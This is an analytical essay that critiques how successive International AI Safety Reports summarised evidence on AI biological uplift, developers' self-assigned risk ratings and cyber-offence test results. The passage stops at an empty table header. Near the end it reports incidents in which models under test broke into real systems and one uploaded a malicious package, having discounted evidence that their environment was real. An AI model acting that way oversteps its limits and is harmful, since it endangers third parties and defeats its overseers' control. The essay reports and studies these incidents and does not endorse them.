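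Each group had only eight to ten people. Groups that small can clearly show a difference as large as the one for Opus 4, but the exact figure is unreliable. OpenAI's trial, one of the earlier studies that Bengio and colleagues criticise for small samples, was several times larger.

"Real-world" also overstates how realistic the study was. Participants used a model to write plans, which graders then marked. This is more realistic than a set of exam questions, but nobody acquired anything. The phrase could lead an official to think that researchers had observed people overcoming practical obstacles.

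The section's heading describes the evidence on uplift as "mixed", the word Bengio had used in the interim report. In 2024, the word referred to a small body of research in which the two main trials had found no significant effect. In 2026, it referred to those trials and a newer one that had found a large effect. An official who compared the editions by their wording would conclude that little had changed, despite the new result. Since the models had improved a great deal in between, that result is probably more useful to governments for judging current systems than an average of all three.

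Later in the section, Bengio and colleagues write that "controlled studies and new benchmarks" suggest AI can assist weapons development substantially more than the internet alone. The plural "studies" makes the evidence sound broader than it is, because the section describes only one controlled study with that result. The benchmarks compare models with experts and don't include a group of novices using only the internet, so they can't support a claim about how much more AI helps than the internet alone.

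### How the practical barriers became less certain

The wording about the remaining obstacles weakened as the evidence about AI's knowledge grew. In the Executive Summary of the 2025 report, Bengio states as fact that developing such weapons still requires substantial additional resources and expertise. In the 2026 summary, Bengio and colleagues write that it "remains difficult to assess" how far material barriers still hold people back. In the section text, they write that "some experts" still see equipment, materials and complex procedures as serious obstacles for novices.

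The references suggest that the doubt about the barriers did not come from new research. The 2026 report cites three works for the experts' view, and none is a new experiment showing that the barriers have fallen. Two date from 2014 and also appear in the interim report. The third is *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2025 paper by Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues, which the section also cites for its criticism of the early uplift studies.

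There is still a reasonable case for removing the reassuring sentence. If models can diagnose laboratory problems better than most specialists, it is less safe to assume that lack of skill will stop a novice. The older works describe weapons programmes that didn't have chatbots, so they can't show how much a chatbot would help. But this is an inference from test scores, and the summary doesn't explain it. An official who compared the two editions would notice the missing sentence but not learn why it was removed.

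The 2026 summary also leaves out both main results, the 94% figure and the uplift study. Instead, it mentions expert-level laboratory instructions and the companies' decisions to add safeguards. The sentence about instructions is accurate, but it includes no test or number, so a reader can't judge whether "expert-level" means a narrow lead on a written exam or dependable help in a laboratory.

### AI tools for biological design

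The full editions also cover specialised AI tools that predict or design biological structures. The worry about these tools is that they could help experts make something more dangerous than what already exists, whereas the worry about chatbots is that they could help novices catch up.

A chart in the 2025 report shows biological AI tools alongside o1. One tool predicted how proteins bind to small molecules with 90% accuracy, compared with 42% for the previous best. Another predicted 66% of the coronavirus variants that later became dominant, compared with 17% for earlier models. Bengio notes that such predictions could help researchers prepare vaccines in advance or help an attacker evade immunity.

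Showing these results on the same chart as o1's answers to weapons questions makes them all look like measures of the same danger. A correct protein structure is an ordinary scientific achievement that drug developers use every day. It is evidence of risk only in combination with a malicious expert, a laboratory and a design that works. Bengio warns in the caption that the scores are hard to compare, but anyone who copies the chart into a presentation may leave the caption out.

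By 2026, the section had better evidence about who can obtain biological AI tools. Bengio and colleagues cite a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe that judged 23% of the highest-performing tools to have high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source. The research organisation Epoch AI separately surveyed 375 biological AI tools and found that only 3% had any safeguards.

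The Key Information box condenses this to the statement that most biological AI tools are open-weight. The 61.5% refers only to the tools with high misuse potential, though the box's statement may still be true. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 14%, so roughly one in seven of the best tools was both high-risk and fully open. That figure is more useful than the box's statement to a government considering restrictions, because it suggests that rules could be limited to a minority of tools.

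The section also covers the first virus whose entire genome an AI model designed. Bengio and colleagues immediately add that it infects bacteria, not people. Putting the caveat right beside the claim is good practice, since anyone who quotes the passage is likely to include both.

### The laboratory trial that came too late

All three editions identify the same missing experiment, a test of whether AI helps novices do the laboratory work. The 2026 report notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had helped fund a study of novices whose results were not yet available.

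The results came out later in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted real laboratory tasks that served as a harmless stand-in for part of weapons development.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

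This trial is the best public evidence so far on the question governments have been asking since 2023, and it supports the view that practical skill remains a serious barrier. It also shows why written tests are a poor substitute for practical ones. Models from the same year outscored virologists on such written tests and greatly improved novices' plans, yet hardly anyone in the trial finished the work, with or without a model's help.

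The doubt in the interim report's footnote applies here too. With nine successes in total, the trial can show that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it cannot rule out that they gave a modest advantage. Models have improved since then.

The trial's results came out after the 2026 report, so no edition could include them. An official who relies on that report will find one uplift study with a large effect, in which people wrote plans, and a note that the results for novices were still to come.

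## How companies' ratings of their own models became evidence

The International AI Safety Report cites both test results and the decisions companies made after seeing them. For example, Bengio reports in the Key Findings of the 2025 report that OpenAI raised its biological risk rating from "low" to "medium" after testing o1. The Executive Summary gives the tests and the new rating in consecutive sentences, so a reader could easily count them as two separate signs of danger, although the rating is OpenAI's interpretation of those same tests.

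The interpretation is only useful to readers who know what the two words mean. Neither summary defines them or names OpenAI. The biological section names OpenAI but doesn't define the company's rating scale.

### What "medium" meant

The definitions come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the policy in force when the company tested o1. OpenAI rated each model in four categories, one of which covered all CBRN threats, from chemical to nuclear:

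| CBRN level | What the model can do | What OpenAI committed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Give information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | Nothing extra |
| Medium | Meaningfully help existing experts create a known threat | Nothing extra |
| High | Help an expert develop a new threat, or meaningfully help someone with basic training create one | Tighten security and hold back release until safeguards lower the risk to medium |
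| Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, help anyone create a known one, or do the engineering itself | Stop further development until safeguards lower the risk to high |

On OpenAI's scale, a "medium" biological risk meant that a model could help people who were already experts. OpenAI said that at this level "risk is limited as experts already have significant domain expertise". It also called its thresholds speculative. In ordinary English, though, a "medium" risk sounds like a moderate chance of an attack. A few words in the Key Findings, such as "medium, meaning useful to experts", would have prevented most of the confusion.

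The phrase "its best model" is also easy to misread, because OpenAI gave the higher rating to a newer model and did not re-rate the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives GPT-4o a low CBRN rating, and o1 then received a medium one.

Under the framework, OpenAI's Preparedness team ran the tests and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body appointed by the company's leadership. The group made a recommendation, the CEO or someone the CEO had chosen made the decision, and the board could reverse it. OpenAI also promised independent third-party audits, but it did not give outsiders a vote on the rating.

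The new rating had almost no practical effect, since OpenAI could release any model rated medium or below. The overall rating stayed at medium, because a model's overall rating was its highest in any category and the advisory group had already considered GPT-4o a borderline medium risk for persuasion. The o1 models were rated medium for persuasion and CBRN and low in the other two categories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons*.

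A rise from medium to high would have mattered much more, because it would have delayed the release. For known threats, a high rating depended on whether the model could help people with only basic training. According to The Decoder, OpenAI rated the risk "only" medium partly because it concluded that non-experts could not use o1 to create biological threats. The Key Findings therefore repeat a rating that was based partly on an untested judgement about novices.

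### OpenAI drops the words

Eleven weeks after the 2025 report came out, OpenAI abolished the "low" and "medium" levels. The company explained in the change log of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. The Key Findings had thus singled out a change between two levels that, by OpenAI's own account, made no practical difference. Bengio could not have known about the revision in January, but the 2023 framework already showed that a medium rating created no new obligations.

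The new framework has two thresholds. OpenAI describes a High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a Critical capability as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningfully more help creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Because that baseline predates ChatGPT, a new model can reach High even if older chatbots already give the same help.

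OpenAI replaced its rating scale between the 2025 and 2026 reports. The new scale has no level for a model that only helps experts reproduce known threats, which was the basis for o1's medium rating. An official who reads "medium" in the 2025 report and "High capability" in the 2026 report will probably assume, wrongly, that OpenAI's models moved up one step on a single scale.

Outsiders can't work out a model's rating from its published scores. OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but its advisory group then makes what the company calls a "holistic judgment", which also considers how reliable the tests are.

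### The 2025 releases

In the Executive Summary of the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues write that multiple developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after they "could not exclude the possibility" that these could assist novices in developing biological or chemical weapons. A box in the biological section identifies four models from three companies:

| Company | Model | Company's label | Reason given in the box |
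|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | AI Safety Level 3 | Tests found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking | High capability | A "precautionary approach" given a lack of "definitive evidence" |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early warning alert for a Critical Capability Level | The model triggered the alert for chemical and biological risk |

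The sentence in the Executive Summary fits Anthropic and OpenAI well. It fits Google less well, because the box attributes no statement to Google about novices or about what the company could not rule out. The box reports that a Google model set off an alert, and Google's framework ties such alerts to thresholds in its early warning tests. That could be stronger evidence than a company's uncertainty, but the box does not describe the test or the score that triggered the alert. An early warning also does not establish that the model has reached the dangerous level.

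The additional safeguards include filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. OpenAI had described its plans before releasing either of its two models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*, the company would train models to refuse dangerous requests or answer them safely, and use automated systems to block suspicious biological activity. It would also suspend accounts that broke its rules, involve the police where appropriate and tighten its own security.

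### What a precaution can show

A company that adds safeguards because it can't rule out a danger hasn't established that the danger exists. Its decision should worry an official less if the company takes precautions readily.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could meaningfully help novices build a weapon, and that the developer would add safeguards to 95% of dangerous models. If the developer would also add them to half of all harmless models, news of the safeguards should raise the official's estimate from 10% to about 17%. If it would add them to only a tenth of harmless models, the estimate should rise to about 51%. These figures are invented. The real ones are unknown, so nobody can say how alarming the 2025 decisions were.

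A cautious company will sensibly take many precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, because a single mistake could be catastrophic. Fortune (2025) quotes Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that 99% performance is not enough in this area and that the company needs "near perfection". But a precaution is weaker evidence about a model when the company taking it is more cautious.

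Decisions by three companies are not three independent confirmations, because companies that borrow from each other's rules may also share each other's mistakes. OpenAI notes in its 2025 framework that its capability reports parallel Anthropic's policy and that Meta's framework partly informed OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track.

The laboratory trial published in February 2026 partly tests the companies' ratings. Novices with AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices without it. This does not mean the companies were wrong to add safeguards, since they had to decide before the result was available. But an official who had taken the safeguards as proof that the models could enable novices to make weapons would have had to reconsider within weeks.

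### Why the decisions still belong in the report

Companies can run tests that outsiders can't. For instance, OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse dangerous requests, while the public gets versions trained to refuse them. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers also know what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests, and that they don't disclose much of this information. When a company withholds a result, its decision may be the only public sign of what it found.

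Filters need extra computing power, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. A company that accepts these drawbacks probably takes the danger seriously. Governments also benefit from knowing that three leading developers thought their models might be close to a dangerous threshold, so leaving this out of the 2026 report would have been a serious mistake.

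The companies write the thresholds and then judge whether their own models have crossed them. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) criticises OpenAI's original framework as "self-policed and self-defined" and warns that business interests could influence its ratings. Those interests could push the ratings up or down. Under the 2023 rules, a high rating would have delayed a release, which gave OpenAI a reason to keep ratings low. But a high rating also makes the model look powerful and the developer look responsible.

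*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) makes the harsher criticism that the newer framework does not require OpenAI to evaluate any risk and lets the CEO decide whether evaluations happen at all. This seems too strong, since OpenAI states that every model the framework covers goes through automated tests before release. However, the company's own advisory group decides unclear cases about which models are covered, and the company's leadership can reject the group's recommendations. The criticism is therefore right that the framework gives outsiders no guarantee.

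Labels from different companies are also hard to compare. In their survey of safety frameworks, Bengio and colleagues show that Meta commits not to release a model with a "high" rating, while OpenAI can release a High model once it has safeguards. xAI bases its thresholds on scores in public benchmarks. A government that ranked models by their labels would be comparing company policies as much as the danger each model poses.

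Inferring that a model without extra safeguards is harmless would be just as unsafe. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. A future OpenAI model could therefore be as capable of helping a novice as ChatGPT Agent but have weaker safeguards.

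Evidence can also become circular. eWeek's article about OpenAI's warning mentions that the International AI Safety Report had already highlighted the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons. A reader could take this as independent support for OpenAI's concern, but much of the 2025 report's evidence on language models had come from OpenAI.

### How much of this readers learn

The 2026 report describes company decisions more openly than the previous report did. The box in the biological section names the models and the frameworks and makes clear that Anthropic and OpenAI lacked definitive evidence, so a specialist is unlikely to mistake their precautions for proof.

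The shorter summaries do not mention that definitive evidence is lacking. On the page of key developments, Bengio and colleagues write that testing could not rule out that the models could "meaningfully help" novices, but the Executive Summary drops "meaningfully" and refers only to whether the models could "assist" them. No company could rule that out, because even a biology textbook assists a novice a little.

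The main warnings about the frameworks appear more than forty pages after the box, in the section on risk management, which the box cross-references. Bengio and colleagues write that companies define their thresholds differently and rarely make them quantitative, and that there are no standardised external audits. They add that "no established mechanism currently exists" for validating developers' decisions about acceptable risk before a release. Readers of the Executive Summary learn that risk management is largely voluntary, but not that thresholds differ or that nobody routinely checks the decisions.

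### From voluntary frameworks to law

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when some of the practices in them were becoming legal requirements. The EU's AI Act imposes safety and transparency duties on developers of general-purpose AI, and more than two dozen companies had signed its supporting code of practice by December 2025. California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bengio and colleagues considered it too early to judge the effect of these laws. None of the laws they describe sets a common threshold for biological risk, so even where companies must disclose more of their reasoning, their labels may still mean different things.

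By late 2026, all three companies had released newer models than the four in the box. A company can change what its labels mean between models, so an official comparing a newer model's rating with those from 2025 needs to check which version of the framework the company used.

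## How cyber test results became summary sentences

OpenAI raised its biological rating for o1 but left the model's cyber rating at "low". The Key Findings of the 2025 report mention only the increase, in a sentence that also covers hacking, so a reader could easily assume that OpenAI had become more worried about hacking too. The low cyber rating appears only in the section text.

Cyber results should be easier to summarise than biological ones, because testers can let a model attack a practice system without endangering anyone. But the summaries sometimes describe success on a narrow exercise as if it were a general ability to hack. Several of their statements have become outdated, one within three months.

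### What each edition concluded

The interim report found "no substantial evidence yet" that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks and so give attackers the advantage. This sentence combines a claim about what AI can do with a claim about who would benefit, but the tests behind it measured only what AI can do. Models could solve basic exercises and hack a highly insecure website on their own, but they failed at tasks that required planning several steps ahead.

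That was a fair summary in May 2024. The Key Information box was slightly more cautious than the section text. Bengio writes in the box that AI "could uplift" people's hacking skills, but in the text he states as fact that it reduces the cost and expertise an attack requires.

Eight months later, the box in the 2025 report described the risks as "growing but currently limited". The word "limited" seems to be based on tests in which models completed tasks of "low- and medium-complexity". Neither edition defines these levels or explains what counts as "sophisticated", so an official can't tell what test result would have led the report to describe the risk as more than limited.

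The Executive Summary keeps the phrase about complexity but drops "growing but currently limited". Instead, Bengio writes that new research "has confirmed" that AI's capabilities for cyber offence are "significantly advancing". The Executive Summary therefore describes a trend, without the level of risk given in the box.

The Key Findings are further from the evidence. One bullet point covers hacking along with several other risks, and in it Bengio reports that some experts think "such risks are decades away". Yet the cyber section describes state-sponsored hackers who were already using AI in their work. The experts were presumably thinking of something much more destructive, which Bengio doesn't specify in the Key Findings.

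In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report cited "strong evidence" that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers "actively use AI". The two earlier conclusions, "no substantial evidence" and "growing", were mostly about what models could do in tests, while this one is about what attackers do with them, so it is not the next step in the same series. The claim that attackers actively use AI would also have been true in January 2025, though the evidence for it was weaker.

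### The scores behind "significantly advancing"

The 2025 report supports its claim about progress with a chart of three tests. For the first, Ristea, Mavroudis and Hicks (*AI Cyber Risk Benchmark*, 2024) asked six models to trigger flaws in a modified copy of Nginx, a widely used web server. The second, *Cybench* (2024), is a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The third is a set of high-school-level capture-the-flag exercises that OpenAI (2024) ran for its o1 system card.

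| Test | Rise in the chart | Numbers behind it | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ristea and colleagues' web server test | 21% to 79% | 3 of 14, then 11 of 14 | Planted flaws that the model triggered |
| Stanford CRFM's Cybench | 10% to 17.5% | 4 of 40, then 7 of 40 | Tasks in which the model obtained the flag |
| OpenAI's high-school exercises | 20% to 43% | Not in the 2025 report | Exercises solved |

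Bengio attributes the 79% to o1, but the model was o1-preview, an early version. The percentages are right, but they differ from those in the paper by Ristea and colleagues, who divide by 17 and so give 64.71% for o1-preview and 17.65% for GPT-4o. The flaws are numbered up to 17, but three numbers are missing, so there were only 14 flaws to find.

The caption's arithmetic is more accurate than its claim that o1 was "autonomously detecting" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. The testers did much of the detecting. They gave the model the files that contained the flaw, repaired all the other planted flaws and told the model which type of error to cause. The model then had up to eight attempts to write an input that caused that error, and could criticise its last attempt before trying again.

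This test requires skill, and five of the six models mostly failed it. But an attacker breaking into a web server first has to work out which of its many files contains a flaw. After triggering the error, the attacker still has to use it to take control of the machine.

The rise from 21% to 79% also depends on a single model, o1-preview. The other five triggered two or three flaws each. They include o1-mini, which OpenAI released alongside o1-preview, and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that came out a month later. The chart shows only the best new model of each month, so it leaves out o1-mini's two flaws. This is sensible for officials, who need to know what the most capable model can do, but it makes progress look more general than it was.

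The section omits one of the more worrying results. Testing o1-preview on all 14 flaws cost $31, or about $2.80 for each flaw it triggered, so an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

Bengio inaccurately calls the Cybench results "vulnerability detection rates". A model that detects a weakness but fails to exploit it gets no credit. Capture-the-flag tasks can also involve other skills, such as breaking a cipher, so a model can score without detecting any software flaw. "Tasks solved" would have been correct and shorter. The 2026 report uses a better description, "performance on professional-level capture-the-flag exercise tasks".

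The improvement on Cybench was also small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved three more tasks than Claude 3 Opus, a difference that could be partly luck. o1-preview, which had produced the largest rise on the chart, solved only four of the 40 Cybench tasks, the same number as Claude 3 Opus, a model six months older. o1-preview probably did better on the test by Ristea and colleagues because they gave it the relevant code, while a Cybench task requires it to explore a system and run commands over many steps.

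The caption doesn't name the models that scored 20% and 43% on OpenAI's exercises. OpenAI updated the source on 5 December 2024, the day of the evidence cut-off, and it now covers a newer version of o1. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the test, because the exercises are OpenAI's own.

The section text is more balanced than the chart. It reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 did no better than earlier versions on the company's own capture-the-flag tests. It also explains that breaking into a network is harder than finding flaws in code, because the attacker starts with little knowledge of the target, has to change plans along the way, and can fail because of one wrong character. It concludes that AI had shown only "low to moderate success" at breaking into networks. The Executive Summary leaves all of this out and says that cyber capabilities in general were "significantly advancing", although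 the evidence was good for analysing code but weak for hacking networks.

### What the 11 minutes measure

Cybench measures each task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the original competition. Without help, none of the eight models tested could solve a task with a first solve time of more than 11 minutes. This finding gives a better idea of what models could do in 2024 than the percentages. The International AI Safety Report includes it in the section text, and writes in the Key Information box that AI can exploit vulnerabilities that "take the fastest human security teams minutes to find".

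The 11-minute figure is the time taken by the fastest expert team in a competition, and a typical professional might need hours for the same task. An official could easily take it to mean that AI could do 11 minutes of a hacker's work, which would understate the models' best results. Those results were rare, though, since the best model failed 33 of the 40 tasks.

The words "without help" also matter, because GPT-4o solved a task with a first solve time of 52 minutes when the testers split the tasks into smaller steps. An attacker with some training could do the same, so 52 minutes may be the more relevant figure for a government worried about moderately skilled criminals. The 2025 report leaves this figure out, though it does list attacks by people and AI working together as something researchers need to study.

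A few lines before the 11-minute figure, Bengio reports that several models, some of them working in pairs, did about as well as people who had around 35 minutes per task. The 35 minutes come from a different study and describe how long the human participants had, while the 11 minutes describe how quickly the best team finished, so the two figures are not rival estimates of the same ability.

### Why scores can be too high or too low

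Both full editions warn that cyber scores can be misleadingly high or low. A score may be too high because many practice tasks come from public websites, so a model may have seen the code and even the solutions during training. Ristea and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing a project that DARPA had recently released.

A score may be too low because the testers did not draw out the model's full ability, or because a near miss counts as a failure. In the web server test, GPT-4o failed one task because it sent the wrong type of request, and the testers found that changing the type would have triggered the flaw. Bengio points out that a person with moderate experience could easily correct mistakes of this kind. On another task, o1-preview refused to continue partway through, which probably lowered its score without showing any lack of skill.

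Bengio and colleagues add that outsiders have reportedly got better performance from some models than pre-release testing did, by using scaffolding (software that helps a model use tools and organise its work). They also warn that skill at analysing source code does not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker can't see, a caution the 2025 chart should have included.

Success on easy tasks is also a poor predictor of success on hard ones. In 2025, one AI system finished in the top 3% at picoCTF, a high-school-level contest, but solved no challenges at PlaidCTF, a professional one.

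These errors do not necessarily cancel out. Attackers can use better tools, try repeatedly and have a person fix near misses, so scores that are too low are probably the bigger danger for governments. Neither edition's Executive Summary applies any of these warnings to the cyber results.

### The 77% claim

The cyber paragraph in the 2026 Executive Summary contains one test result. In one competition, Bengio and colleagues write, "an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software". This sounds as if a single program searched ordinary software and found about three quarters of all its vulnerabilities.

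The section text identifies the competition as the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and describes the flaws as "introduced by the competition organisers". The 77% therefore covers only flaws planted in real software. Organisers have to plant flaws to calculate a percentage, because nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a real program contains. The competitors also found some natural flaws, but nobody can say what share of the total those were.

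The phrase "an AI agent" is also wrong, and the section text repeats the mistake with "one AI system". DARPA's August 2025 results announcement, which the section cites, gives the 77% as the combined result of the finalist teams. Seven teams competed in the final, and none found that many flaws alone, so an attacker with only one of their systems would have found fewer. The combined total is higher because each system catches some flaws that the others miss.

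In the Key Information box, Bengio and colleagues add that the result placed the agent "in the top 5% of over 400 (mostly human) teams". That ranking matches a different contest, described in Petrov and Volkov's *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation* (2025), which the section cites elsewhere. Petrov and Volkov opened a capture-the-flag contest with about 400 teams to AI entrants, which placed in the top 5%. The ranking can't refer to DARPA's final, where every competitor used an AI system, so Bengio and colleagues appear to have merged the two results.

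The box therefore combines two impressive results to describe an agent that doesn't exist, one that found 77% of the flaws in real software and also beat 95% of hacking teams. An accurate version would be hardly any longer: "In one competition, AI systems from seven teams together found 77% of the flaws that organisers had planted in real software."

Even that sentence would omit that the competition's purpose was defence. Because the paragraph is about cyberattacks, most readers will take the 77% as a measure of what attackers can do, although it measures defenders' abilities at least as much.

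The 2025 report has a milder version of the same problem. According to its Key Information box, AI systems had exploited vulnerabilities in "real open source software projects". But part of the evidence came from an earlier round of the DARPA competition, which also used planted flaws.

Both editions had better evidence about natural flaws. The 2025 report describes how Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities, helped find an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The Executive Summary is, unusually, more careful than the section text here, because it specifies that the AI made the discovery "with human assistance". The 2026 report adds the example of a critical flaw in a database engine, of a type that can give attackers control of a computer. These cases can't be turned into a percentage, but finding such flaws is much closer to what a real attacker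 does.

Some testers now design whole sets of tests this way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests in which OpenAI's model attacked off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws or prepared way in. A future edition could use such results to give readers the answer they probably thought they were getting from the 77%.

### Criminals and state hackers

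Evidence from real attacks avoids the problems of testing on practice systems. The 2025 report describes state-sponsored groups that had reportedly used AI to translate technical papers, study published vulnerabilities, fix errors in their code and develop ways for malware to avoid detection. The Executive Summary mentions only that such groups were "actively exploring AI to survey target systems". This leaves out the most worrying use and makes the groups sound less advanced than they were.

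A year later, underground markets were selling ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Researchers had also found malware that contacts an AI service while running to get new code for evading antivirus software. Bengio and colleagues treat this malware as experimental because it stops working when the AI provider suspends the attacker's account. Building a model into the malware would avoid that weakness, but current models are too large.

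This evidence supports the 2026 Executive Summary's statement that attackers are "actively using" AI, even though much of it comes from AI and security companies. It does not establish how many attacks AI has caused or how much worse AI has made attacks.

Bengio and colleagues try to separate the use of AI from its effect in a table of recent trends. For example, they quote a security company's finding that the amount of data stolen by ten major ransomware families rose by 92.7%. They judge that AI's contribution to the trend in data theft was limited and probably secondary to other causes, but add that some attackers would probably not have acted without AI. Without this explanation, a reader would probably attribute the whole increase to AI.

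The 2026 report is inconsistent about AI's overall effect on cyberattacks. In the Key Information box, Bengio and colleagues call it "uncertain" whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, but in the section text they write that AI "is contributing to observed increases in attack speed and scale". An official could quote either statement, but the one in the box is easier to defend because, as they explain later in the section, an increase in recorded attacks may partly reflect better detection.

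### Who benefits more

Every edition leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, although the models improved greatly over the period. The interim report found no substantial evidence of a shift towards attackers. The 2025 report says the effect on the balance "remains unclear", and the 2026 Executive Summary says it "remains uncertain" which side will benefit more.

The lack of an answer is justified. A defender can use the same AI as an attacker to find a flaw and fix it first. By late 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both announced AI agents that find and repair flaws in software. But defenders also have to install the fixes. After programmers fixed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used security software, many systems remained exposed for weeks because administrators were slow to install the update.

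The 2025 section is more definite than its summaries. Bengio writes there that AI is likely to tip the balance towards attackers "only under specific conditions". Either AI would have to automate tasks needed for attacks but not the matching defences, or attackers would need access to advanced AI that some defenders lack.

The rest of the paragraph suggests that the second condition was already close to being met, which makes this less reassuring than it sounds. Defenders face constraints that attackers don't. Small businesses may be unable to afford AI defences, hospitals have tight security budgets and complicated old networks, and operators of electricity substations have to be cautious about installing anything new.

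"Uncertain" is a reasonable answer for the world as a whole, but it leaves out large differences between defenders. A bank that checks all its code with AI may become safer while a hospital with old software becomes easier to attack. The 2025 report's section on cyber risk singles out hospitals as vulnerable, but a health minister who reads only the Executive Summary of either full edition will not learn this.

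It is also unclear what would change the conclusion. The International AI Safety Report names factors that will affect the balance between attackers and defenders, including who gets access to new models, but it doesn't propose a way to measure which way the balance has moved. One possible measure would compare how quickly attackers exploit newly published flaws with how quickly defenders install the fixes. The 2026 table quotes Microsoft's finding that attackers' faster use of new flaws was affecting the time available to fix them, but uses it only to show that this kind of activity is increasing.

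Events since February 2026 suggest that restricting access is a weak form of protection. Some developers limit their strongest cyber tools to approved organisations, which should give defenders time to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in May that defenders were losing this advantage sooner than expected. Anthropic had announced its Mythos Preview model a month earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already nearly as good at finding and exploiting flaws.

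### Attacks without a human operator

In the 2025 report, Bengio writes that published systems "have not yet autonomously executed real-world intrusions". This does not cover criminals' and intelligence agencies' own systems, because they don't publish them.

The first serious challenge to this statement was Anthropic's November 2025 report of an automated intrusion, which came a month too late for the first Key Update. The attacker had automated 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in only at critical decision points. That figure measures the AI's share of the work, so it does not show how close the AI was to managing alone. If the remaining 10–20% included every important decision, the attack might have failed without a person. Even so, the automation let a few people do far more than they otherwise could.

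Bengio and colleagues give the percentage in the section text of the 2026 report, but in the Key Information box they omit it and write that AI systems "cannot yet execute" cyberattacks autonomously. The same bullet point ends with a weaker claim, that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack. The evidence supports only the weaker claim, because attackers rarely describe their methods and a victim may be unable to tell how much of an attack was automated.

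The stronger claim held for less than three months. At the end of April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in two out of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had completed it in three out of ten, and according to Axios, no earlier model had done so. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models' results means very little.

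In the section text, Bengio and colleagues had written that AI systems could not "reliably" carry out long attacks. A system that succeeds in three of ten attempts is not reliable, but it may still be useful to an attacker. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and nobody notices the failures, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. But on a real network, the first failure might alert the defenders.

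Within months, models had broken into real systems too. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between late July and early September 2026. All four happened during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

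The incidents show that AI has broken into real systems on its own. Because nobody had planned to attack those systems, they don't show that criminals can do the same with the models available to them. The incidents also fit badly into the 2026 report, which treats cyberattacks as a form of malicious use, because no malicious user was involved. A government that plans its defences from that section would prepare for criminals and hostile states, but not for a test that goes wrong.

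The main cyber statements in the three editions have therefore aged very differently:

| Edition | Statement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | There is no substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | Overtaken by the 32-step simulated attack |
| 2025 report | AI has shown it can do tasks of low and medium complexity | True, but far too low as a description of current models |
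| 2025 report | No published system has autonomously carried out a real intrusion | Overtaken by the incidents that Anthropic disclosed |
| 2026 report | AI cannot yet carry out attacks autonomously | Overtaken first in simulation, then on real systems |
| 2026 report | AI cannot reliably carry out long attacks | Doubtful, since two models sometimes could by April and developers have released stronger ones since |
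| 2026 report | Criminals and state-linked attackers use AI | Still true |
| All three | It is unclear whether AI favours attackers or defenders | Still unsettled |

The cyber paragraph in the 2026 Executive Summary is less outdated than the Key Information box, mainly because it doesn't mention any limits on what AI can do. An official who reads only that paragraph won't conclude that autonomous attacks are impossible, but won't learn that an attacker had already automated most of a real attack either. The paragraph's clearest error is the 77% figure, which was already wrong when the report was published.

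## How the report words uncertainty

Several of the cyber statements that later events made outdated contained a qualifying word such as "yet" or "reliably". These words, called hedges, limit how strongly a writer commits to a claim. An official needs to notice what each one limits, because a hedge about how much AI helps raises different questions from a hedge about whether anyone has checked.

### Six kinds of hedge

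| What the hedge does | Example | Edition | What an official still has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
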